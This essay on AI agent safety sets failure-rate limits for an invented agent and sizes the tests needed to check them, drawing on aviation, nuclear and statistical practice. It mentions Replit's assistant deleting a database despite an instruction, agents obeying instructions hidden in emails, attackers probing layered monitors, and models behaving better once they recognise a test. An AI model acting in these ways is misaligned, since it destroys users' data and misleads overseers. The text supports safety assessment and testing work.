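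Any system that can delete records has some chance of deleting the wrong ones. No finite number of clean tests can rule out a positive failure rate, so a developer could never show that it had met a limit of zero. Taken literally, the limit would prevent every release. In practice, the developer would release the system anyway, under an unstated limit that customers could not examine. A limit of zero also favours developers with poor monitoring, who can go on believing that they have met it.

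Anaesthesia is an encouraging example of how a profession can treat every death as worth studying without claiming a rate of zero. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anaesthesiologists and their insurers began pooling claims to find out what was going wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many regard this work as a major cause.

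A small stated limit is a more honest promise than zero failures, but zero tolerance is still a good rule for how a developer responds. The developer can investigate every serious event, even when much of the allowance is left. It can also rule out some failures by withholding permissions, because an agent without the means to delete a database cannot delete one. This reduces exposure to zero without requiring a zero failure rate. Software that the model cannot override has to enforce the restriction, since an instruction alone did not stop Replit's assistant.

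### Budgets that cannot be traded

Aviation regulators accept that failures will occur but limit them according to the harm they do. They class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require the most severe to be the rarest. The invented agent could have a similar set of severity tiers, here with purely illustrative limits:

| Severity tier | Example | Limit per task | Allowance a month |
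|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misfiled invoice | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious | One customer's records leaked | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Severe | A company's database destroyed | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

The developer may not offset excess failures in one tier with fewer failures in another. Suppose an update reduces misfiled invoices from 9,000 a month to 2,000 but raises leaks from 5 to 15. Total failures fall by more than three-quarters, so the update would pass under a single budget but fail under separate ones. Blocking it is right because, at $100 per misfiled invoice and $1 million per leak, the update would save $700,000 a month but cost $10 million.

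The rule can also block an improvement. Another update might raise leaks from 9 a month to 11 while reducing the expected number of destroyed databases from 0.09 to 0.01. If a destroyed database costs $50 million, the update saves an expected $4 million a month and the two extra leaks cost $2 million, but the update breaks the limit on leaks. A developer could let someone outside the release team grant an exception. Routine exceptions would bring back the trading that the tiers were meant to prevent, so it is probably better to accept that the rule will occasionally reject a safer system.

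Much then depends on who assigns failures to tiers. Rabanser and colleagues describe exposure of personal data as high severity in their instructions to the judging model, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but they count that range as medium when they convert scores to tiers. If each tier had its own budget, this choice would move every leak into a tier that allows more failures. The developer should therefore set the boundaries before seeing the results.

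Luck can also make a failure look minor. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. Nobody is harmed, but the agent could have skipped the same check for an impostor. Developers who rate such failures by the harm they could have caused get a warning while that harm is still avoidable.

The severe tier allows one destroyed database every ten months, so the developer would probably see none for months, whether or not the agent was within that limit. Counting failures after release would therefore come too late, so the limit has to work as a release threshold.

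## How low should the limit be?

One leak per million tasks is a round number, and a customer could fairly ask why the limit isn't ten times higher or lower. To answer, the developer has to name the harm it wants to avoid, decide what probability of that harm is acceptable in a given period, and estimate the exposure over the same period. It can then calculate the highest acceptable failure rate.

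### From tolerated harm to failure rate

Suppose the developer of the invented agent will accept at most a 5% chance of a leak in any month. Write q for this tolerated probability and n for the 10 million tasks. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−np). Setting that equal to q and solving for p gives

p = −ln(1 − q) ÷ n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. When q is small, p is close to q ÷ n. Here −ln(0.95) is 0.051, so the agent may leak in about 5 tasks in a billion, or one in 200 million. This is 200 times stricter than one in a million.

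A monthly tolerance can sound stricter than it is. An agent exactly at this limit has a 5% chance of a leak each month, which gives a 46% chance of at least one leak in a year (1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46). If the developer meant 5% a year, the limit would be about 4 in 10 billion.

The limit also depends on how much customers use the agent. If that use doubles, the failure rate has to halve to keep the monthly risk the same. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can look low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year. Both views are legitimate. At 5 leaks per billion tasks, a customer with 1,000 tasks a month has a 5 in a million chance of a leak each month, however many other customers there are. The developer and society face the total risk from all customers' tasks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier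 AI* (2024) that regulators often set one limit for an individual's risk of death and another for accidents that kill many people at once.

A developer with several harms to limit also has to account for their severity. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer to express the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. If a leak costs $1 million, a 5% monthly chance of one is an expected loss of about $50,000 a month. If a destroyed database costs $50 million, the same expected loss allows only a 0.1% monthly chance, or one destroyed database per 10 billion tasks. A developer that could survive a $1 million loss but not a $50 million one would want an even lower limit for destroyed databases, since an expected loss treats the two risks as equal. Where nobody can put a price on the harm, Campos and colleagues would describe it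 in words and limit its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The 5% is itself a choice, and other industries offer limited guidance. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most seem to have copied another industry or country, which may explain why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Few compared costs and benefits systematically. Limits for large accidents vary widely. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

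Many industries set two limits instead of one. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit may not go ahead. If the risk is between the two, the operator must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's annual risk of death to any one member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Suppose the invented agent is exactly at its limit, with expected losses of $50,000 a month. If an extra check costing $10,000 a month would halve those losses, the developer should install it even though the agent already complies. Critics call the rule vague and say it can discourage innovation.

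The developer must also say which routes to the harm the limit covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If the invented agent could leak records through email, shared files and its own logs, separate limits for the three routes would have to add up to 5 in a billion.

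### Splitting the limit between layers

It would be very hard to build a language model that made a dangerous error in only 5 tasks in a billion. The developer can tolerate many more errors if other software stops most of them. A *fault tree* is a diagram for calculating how often an error gets through. It starts with the unwanted outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. The developer multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and can add the probabilities of failures that are each enough on their own, which is approximately right when those probabilities are small.

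For the invented agent to leak a record, suppose the model must try to send it to the wrong person, a permission check must fail to block the action, and a monitor must fail to stop it:

| Layer | Failure probability | Errors still unstopped each month |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1,000 |
| Permission check | 1 in 100 errors | 10 |
| Monitor | 1 in 200 remaining errors | 0.05 |

Multiplying the three gives 5 in a billion. This method is appealing because each layer fails often enough for the developer to measure its failure rate, while the agent as a whole may not leak for years.

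The multiplication is valid only if the monitor misses 1 in 200 of the errors that the permission check misses. Suppose the developer tests the two safeguards separately on the same 1,000 errors, and the check misses ten while the monitor misses five. There could be no leaks, if the two miss different errors, or as many as five a month, if the check also misses all five of the errors that the monitor misses. Even one leak a month would be a rate of 1 in 10 million tasks, which is 20 times the limit.

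Two safeguards are likely to fail together when they have something in common. If a customer forgets to remove a former employee from its list of authorised recipients, and both safeguards rely on that list, both will let the leak through. Two safeguards built on language models may miss the same leaks, just as programs written by different models tend to fail the same tests. An attacker who can see how the safeguards respond will look for a message that passes both.

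A leak can also bypass the safeguards. If the agent writes customers' records to an unprotected log in one task in 100 million, that adds 10 leaks per billion tasks and triples the total. The agent would then exceed its limit even if the safeguards never failed.

Aircraft engineers have dealt with these problems for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification guidance for manufacturers, warns that independence between failures "may not exist in the practical sense". Manufacturers therefore study which components sit close together, which outside events, such as a bird strike or burst tyre, could damage several at once, and which design or maintenance mistakes could affect supposedly separate systems.

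The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, except in extreme cases such as a physically implausible failure. This rule is useful for agents because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often failures happen. Under this rule, the developer could not let the model delete a database without a separate safeguard, however rarely the model made mistakes.

If two failures together would be catastrophic and one can go unnoticed for more than one flight, the FAA also wants the probability of the hidden failure to be no more than 1 in 1,000. In its worked example, one pair of failures has a combined probability of one in a billion but still breaks the rule, because the hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present. Similarly, if the invented agent's monitor is offline 1% of the time and nobody notices, it misses about 1.5% of errors instead of 0.5%, and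 the leak rate triples.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industrial control

The FAA's limits become 100 times stricter with each step up in severity. A major failure condition, which may injure passengers, should have a probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a hazardous condition, which may kill a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one, which normally destroys the aircraft. A manufacturer should be able to show that a catastrophic failure condition is not expected to occur during the working lives of all aircraft of that type.

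According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the strictest figure comes from a broader objective that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours. Campos and colleagues convert the FAA's limit into one catastrophic event per 114,155 aircraft-years, but this covers a single failure condition. For all 100 together, it would be about one per 1,140 aircraft-years, so aviation is less strict than the one-in-a-billion figure suggests.

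The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidelines that are a closer model for software updates because they cover changes to existing plants. The NRC compares a plant's risk with two reference levels, which are 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to the reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release of radioactivity. If a change would raise the core damage frequency by less than 1 in a million per year, the NRC will consider it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator has to show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

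With the same proportions, an update to the invented agent could add 5 leaks per 100 billion tasks with relatively little scrutiny. It could add 5 per 10 billion if the developer showed that the total stayed below 5 per billion. It is sensible to limit both the total and each increase, because a limit on the total alone would let one careless update use up the remaining allowance. The total could also keep rising over many updates if only each increase were limited.

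IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the levels limit the chance that it fails when needed, from less than 1 in 10 at level 1 to less than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For a function in frequent or continuous use, they limit the rate of dangerous failures, from less than 1 per 100,000 hours at level 1 to less than 1 per 100 million hours at level 4. Rabanser and colleagues give the level 4 requirement as less than 1 in 100,000, but that is the bottom of the level 4 range for rarely needed functions, and the limit is 1 in 10,000.

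| Field | Harm | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year |
| IEC 61508, level 4, rare use | Failure to act when needed | 1 in 10,000 | Demand |
| IEC 61508, level 4, frequent use | Dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
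| Invented agent | One leak | 5 in 1 billion | Task |

These numbers are hard to compare because their units differ. A hundred reactors that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year would average one damaged core a century. An agent that did 10 million tasks a month, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak on each, would average 1,000 leaks a month. The agent's limit of 5 in a billion is numerically close to aviation's, but it applies per task rather than per flight hour. If a task takes six minutes, that limit allows 50 leaks in a billion hours of work.

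The agent's permission check looks much weaker when measured against IEC 61508. The check handles 1,000 errors a month, which the standard counts as frequent use, and misses about one every 73 hours. Even level 1, the standard's lowest safety level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

### Why those industries can use numbers

Aircraft and reactors change slowly, and engineers have observed their failures for decades. The FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use in their calculations, such as 4 cargo compartment fires per 100 million flights. If the FAA has no accepted figure for an event, the manufacturer must justify its own or assume that the event will happen. Manufacturers can also use the record of a similar system already in service.

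This advantage shrinks when designs change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) notes that experience with large light-water reactors, the conventional type, may apply less to new designs. An AI developer may change an agent's model, instructions and tools several times a year, and any of these changes can alter how often it fails. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical arguments about thresholds are sensitive to the assumption that the failure rate stays constant over time (stationarity). In one of its examples, a developer accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. A customer could not interpret either number unless the developer also stated the harm and the unit of exposure.

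Aviation doesn't put a number on every risk, either. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by crew or maintenance workers. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the usual probability rules because evacuations vary too much, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Because manufacturers cannot test every state of a complex, integrated system, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. An AI agent is more like a crew, an evacuation or complex software than a mechanical part such as a hydraulic pump.

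The NRC also describes the lines between its regions of acceptable risk as "intentionally blurry", and accepts that a plant's calculated risk leaves some things out, such as how well the organisation running it performs. A regulator can use imprecise numbers because it also examines the plant's safety margins and layers of defence. An AI developer that adopted only the number would miss these other checks, which are the more dependable part of the method.

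### Should the limit apply to risk or capability?

All of these are *risk thresholds*, limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, defends this practice. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but considers them hard to implement because AI developers have little history to draw on and may encounter unprecedented failures, whereas aviation regulators had data and well-understood failures. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation's methods deal mainly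 with accidents, while AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to obey any risk threshold, but the shortage of data is real.

Critics reply that a capability shows only that harm is possible. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who is likely to attack and how, which makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. The thresholds can also be vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon, has no numerical definition that anyone could enforce consistently.

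SaferAI, the organisation behind Campos and colleagues' framework, would connect the two kinds of threshold. A developer first sets a risk tolerance. It then chooses one indicator of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work, and uses a risk model to set a threshold for each. Any two of these three quantities, the tolerance and the two thresholds, determine the third. For the invented agent, a tolerance of 5 leaks in a billion tasks and a model error rate of 1 in 10,000 mean that the safeguards together may miss 1 error in 20,000. If an update doubled the error rate to 1 in 5,000, the safeguards could miss only 1 in 40,000. A developer that could not achieve this would have to stop development until it could.

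Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk thresholds and use them to choose capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. A risk threshold lets a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, which capability thresholds might accidentally treat very differently. Setting the risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The company may be tempted to lower the estimate instead, which would be easy to do with so little data. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would ultimately be more legitimate judges than companies of how much risk society should accept.

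Recent attempts to estimate these risks bear out their caution. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

AI's contribution is the difference between the expected harm with and without AI. If AI raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 and the probability of success from 1% to 2%, at $1 million per success, the expected harm would rise from $10 million to $40 million, so AI's contribution would be $30 million. Anterola and colleagues calculate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's stages, as in a fault tree. They acknowledge that this ignores correlation between stages.

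The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This is among the better-supported numbers in their calculation. They chose illustrative values for the success probabilities and the effects of AI. They found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons.

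Better methods can at least make the assumptions visible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. Unlike simple multiplication, these networks can account for a shared cause, such as the outdated list that leads to errors in both of the agent's safeguards, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that nuclear engineers use, for advanced AI, but cautions that not every method it lists will suit every developer.

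Another disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. Some developers limit *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what is already available. This avoids blaming a model for harm that would have happened anyway, but the baseline can rise with each release. If ten successive models each increase the risk by 10%, none adds much, yet the final risk is 2.6 times the original. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline prevents this, although the Frontier Model Forum objects that such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

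Most of this dispute concerns misuse of powerful models, but the case for risk thresholds is stronger for accidents caused by agents. The developer of the invented agent knows how many tasks it handles and can study the errors that its safeguards catch. A leak also results directly from the agent's action, whereas a biological attack depends on what many other people do. A capability threshold would help little here, because any agent that can read records and send email can leak them, whether it does so once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion.

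The developer is still tempted to produce a low estimate, and the easiest assumption to abuse is that its safeguards fail independently. If it multiplies the miss rates of its two safeguards, it gets 5 leaks in a billion tasks. If it admits that the monitor may miss half of what the check misses, the same test results give 500 in a billion. To discourage manipulation, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different stages of a risk. This could backfire for layered safeguards, because nobody would be responsible for checking whether the layers fail together. At least one assessor should work only on that question.

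## How much testing would show that the limit is met?

The invented agent may leak records in at most 5 tasks in a billion, which keeps the chance of a leak in any month to 5%. If its developer runs a large set of test tasks and sees no leaks, the agent may be within its limit, or the test may have been too small to include a leak. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the test grows, and the developer can calculate how large the test has to be.

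### A test without failures

If the agent leaks in a fraction p of tasks, n independent tests all pass with a probability of about e^(−np). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a system completes n test tasks without a failure, the 95% *upper confidence bound* on its failure rate is 3 ÷ n. This is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test at that level of confidence, because if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

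To bring the bound down to 5 in a billion, the developer needs nearly 600 million tasks without a failure. At 10 million tasks a month, this is almost five years of traffic. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test takes more than seven years.

An agent that only just meets the limit would probably fail this test. It would average three leaks in 600 million tasks, so it would have a 5% chance of finishing without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent could leak only about once in 5.7 billion tasks, which is 28 times less often than the limit allows.

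The calculation shows only that the test would rarely pass an agent that is over the limit. A clean result therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is within its limit. If most agents of this kind are over the limit, many of those that pass may be over it too.

### A test with failures

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to tests that find failures. If a test finds k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer would have had a 5% chance. When failures are rare, this depends only on the expected number of failures, m = np, and the developer solves

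e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

With k = 0 this is the rule of three again. For the agent's limit of 5 in a billion, it gives:

| Leaks found | m | Tasks needed | Years of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 599 million | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 949 million | 7.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.26 billion | 10.5 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.55 billion | 12.9 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 3.39 billion | 28.3 |

A single leak adds almost three years to the test. The bound gets closer to the observed rate as leaks accumulate. It is 4.7 times the observed rate after one leak and 1.7 times after ten.

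How useful the interval is depends on the unit counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not state how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters more to users, because responses are what they receive, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

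### How often an unsafe model passes

*False certification* means passing a system whose true failure rate is above the limit. Public safety benchmarks are so small that false certification is likely when failures are rare. StrongREJECT, one of eight sets of test prompts that Kaur examined, has 313 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 0.999^313, or 73.1%, chance of giving no harmful responses on a test of that size. With the 520 prompts of another benchmark, AdvBench, the chance is 59.4%. Getting it below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set Kaur examined had 2,100.

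The same benchmarks are large enough to test for more common failures. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. These percentages are calculated from the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, not from any model's test results.

The prompts must also resemble what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Finding no failures on one kind of prompt puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind. Kaur accepts that the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary use, but knows of no large public collection of attacks that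 could be used to check this.

### How much a result should change the developer's mind

A developer usually has some opinion about how likely a model is to be unsafe before testing it. The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a test result should change that opinion. It is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

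Kaur assumes that an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is then (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely with the unsafe model as with the acceptable one. A developer who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44% after it. If one of the 520 prompts had produced a failure, the ratio would have been 1.54 and the chance 61%. The failure would be stronger evidence than the clean run, but both are weak evidence.

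If the failure rates were ten times higher, the clean result would cut the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%, because an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the unsafe rate is above 1.33 in 1,000. Above 2.67 in 1,000, however, both results are evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more than once.

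Kaur's comparison also understates how strongly one failure can count as evidence that a model is unsafe, because it assumes that an unsafe model fails only twice as often as an acceptable one. Suppose the developer of the invented agent is trying to determine whether its leak rate is 5 in a billion or 1 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 tasks with no leaks would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.37, while one leak in the same test would multiply them by about 7,400.

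### Better tests instead of more tests

Testers can also use a *red team*, a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour and changes its approach as it learns. Kaur describes a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign provokes no harmful behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. If unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

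The campaign is informative because it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. A high success rate alone would not make it informative. If it succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original campaign. If it succeeded equally often against both, its failure would provide no evidence. A developer who reports only how often attacks succeed therefore leaves out the comparison between unsafe and acceptable models that readers need to interpret the result.

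These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure them, the developer has to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Laboratories often build unsafe models but, according to Kaur, almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. A campaign of 100 prompts counts as only one trial, because each prompt depends on the response to the last. If the testers don't succeed, the result is weaker evidence of safety when the model has recognised that it is being tested and behaved better than usual.

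A campaign might show that the invented agent no longer obeys instructions hidden in emails. That would be valuable, and it takes far less effort than running 600 million tasks. It would not show that accidental leaks occur in fewer than 5 tasks in a billion, because the campaign tests for a particular weakness and does not sample ordinary work.

### What testing alone cannot show

Software engineers faced this difficulty with aircraft decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It treats the system as a black box, meaning that engineers check its outputs without examining how it works. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait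 an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each repair improves the system less than the last, and the next fault takes longer to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which engineers can rule out only by running the software for a long time again.

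Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a system has run for time t without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t without failing. More generally, after n tasks without a failure, the chance that the next m tasks will also have no failures is n ÷ (n + m).

By this rule, the invented agent would need only 190 million clean tasks, or 19 months of traffic, to have a 95% chance of completing the next month without a leak. This is far fewer than 600 million because the rule averages over all possible leak rates, including those above the limit. After 190 million clean tasks, the developer would be only about 61% confident that the rate was within 5 in a billion.

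Butler and Finelli noted one exception to their pessimism. If a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test each one quickly, a short test can cover centuries of use. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, it would need 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. Running many copies at once could similarly shorten testing for the invented agent. If a test task takes six minutes, 10,000 copies could finish 600 million tasks in 250 days. At ten cents a task, this would cost $60 million.

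Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible, but say the main doubt is then whether the simulated conditions and the method of judging results are trustworthy. The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence someone has the resources to collect. They reject the idea, often attributed to them, that this limit is fixed.

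Standards have not resolved the problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that these tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A developer who already has good reason to trust a system should need less testing. Bayesian statistics can account for this by starting from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But when a test finds few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and almost nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate.

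*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor than a full prior. The assessor might state only 90% confidence that the system has met some engineering goal. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how an assessor's prior confidence changes the amount of testing a self-driving car needs. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, the figure the RAND Corporation had published. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the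 assessor is only 10% confident of this, the car needs 476 million.

To see where these numbers come from, write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the engineering goal and p for the limit. In the worst case, the system has either met the goal exactly, with probability θ, or is just over the limit. Before the test, the odds that it has met the goal are θ ÷ (1 − θ). A clean test of length n multiplies these odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so

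n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε).

For the invented agent, suppose the goal is 100 times stricter than the limit of 5 in a billion. If the developer is 90% confident before testing that the agent meets this goal, the developer needs about 151 million clean tasks, or 15 months of traffic, to show that the limit is met. At 50% confidence, the number rises to about 595 million, nearly the same as under the rule of three, and at 10% it is more than a billion. No amount of clean testing would support a claim stricter than the goal.

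The developer needs evidence to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car could have a simple safety system, separate from its machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The agent's permission check might serve the same purpose. A good record with similar products is harder to use as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes and no failures, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To reach 90%, the developer would therefore need eight comparable agents that had all met the goal. Someone would have had to show that each one leaked in no more than 5 tasks in 100 billion, which is harder than showing it for the new agent alone.

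### After a failure or an update

The conservative method requires much more testing if the test finds a failure. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has had one fatality and a target of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. A conventional Bayesian calculation that favours no rate in advance requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative calculation requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence that the car has met the goal. In the worst case, a car that had met the goal would almost never have a fatality, so a single fatality is strong evidence that the car has not met it.

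Sometimes no amount of further testing can show that the limit is met. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the assessor assumes only that the monitor's total failure rate is not zero, it remains possible that a good monitor never raises false alarms. If so, a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good, and confidence in it stays at zero however many clean runs follow. If the assessor instead assumes that even a good monitor has some small chance of each kind of failure, a finite number of clean runs restores confidence.

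The result is mathematically correct but a poor guide to whether a developer should abandon a system. It does show that assumptions about extremely small rates can seem harmless before a test yet determine what happens after the first failure.

How much testing an updated system needs depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no less safe than the old one. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did. For the invented agent, the equivalent test would take about four months of traffic at 99% confidence and just over three years at 80%. A developer who updates the agent several times a year could not finish the longer test before the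 next update.

### Tests that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that each test provides new information. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one of them will probably pass the rest. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of m and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the effective number of tests is roughly

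n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The invented agent's 600 million clean tasks would then count as about 176 million independent ones, and the developer would need about 2 billion clean tasks to match the evidence from 600 million independent ones.

In the extreme case where every test is a copy of the same task, a system that fails on one task in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many copies the developer runs. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the same problem can arise less visibly when all the tests are too easy or when the developer's method of judging them cannot detect a failure.

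They also show that a long run of clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. At first, clean results raise confidence in the system almost as fast as they would if the tests were certainly independent. But independent tests would eventually reveal any flaw in the system, whereas tests that cannot detect failures would stay clean however long the run. As the run lengthens, the better explanation becomes that the tests cannot detect failures, and under the worst-case prior, confidence in the system falls towards zero.

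This decline depends on the assessor ruling out a perfect system. If the software might contain no faults, that could explain even an endless run without failures. It is reasonable to hope that a short permission check has no faults, but not that a language model has none.

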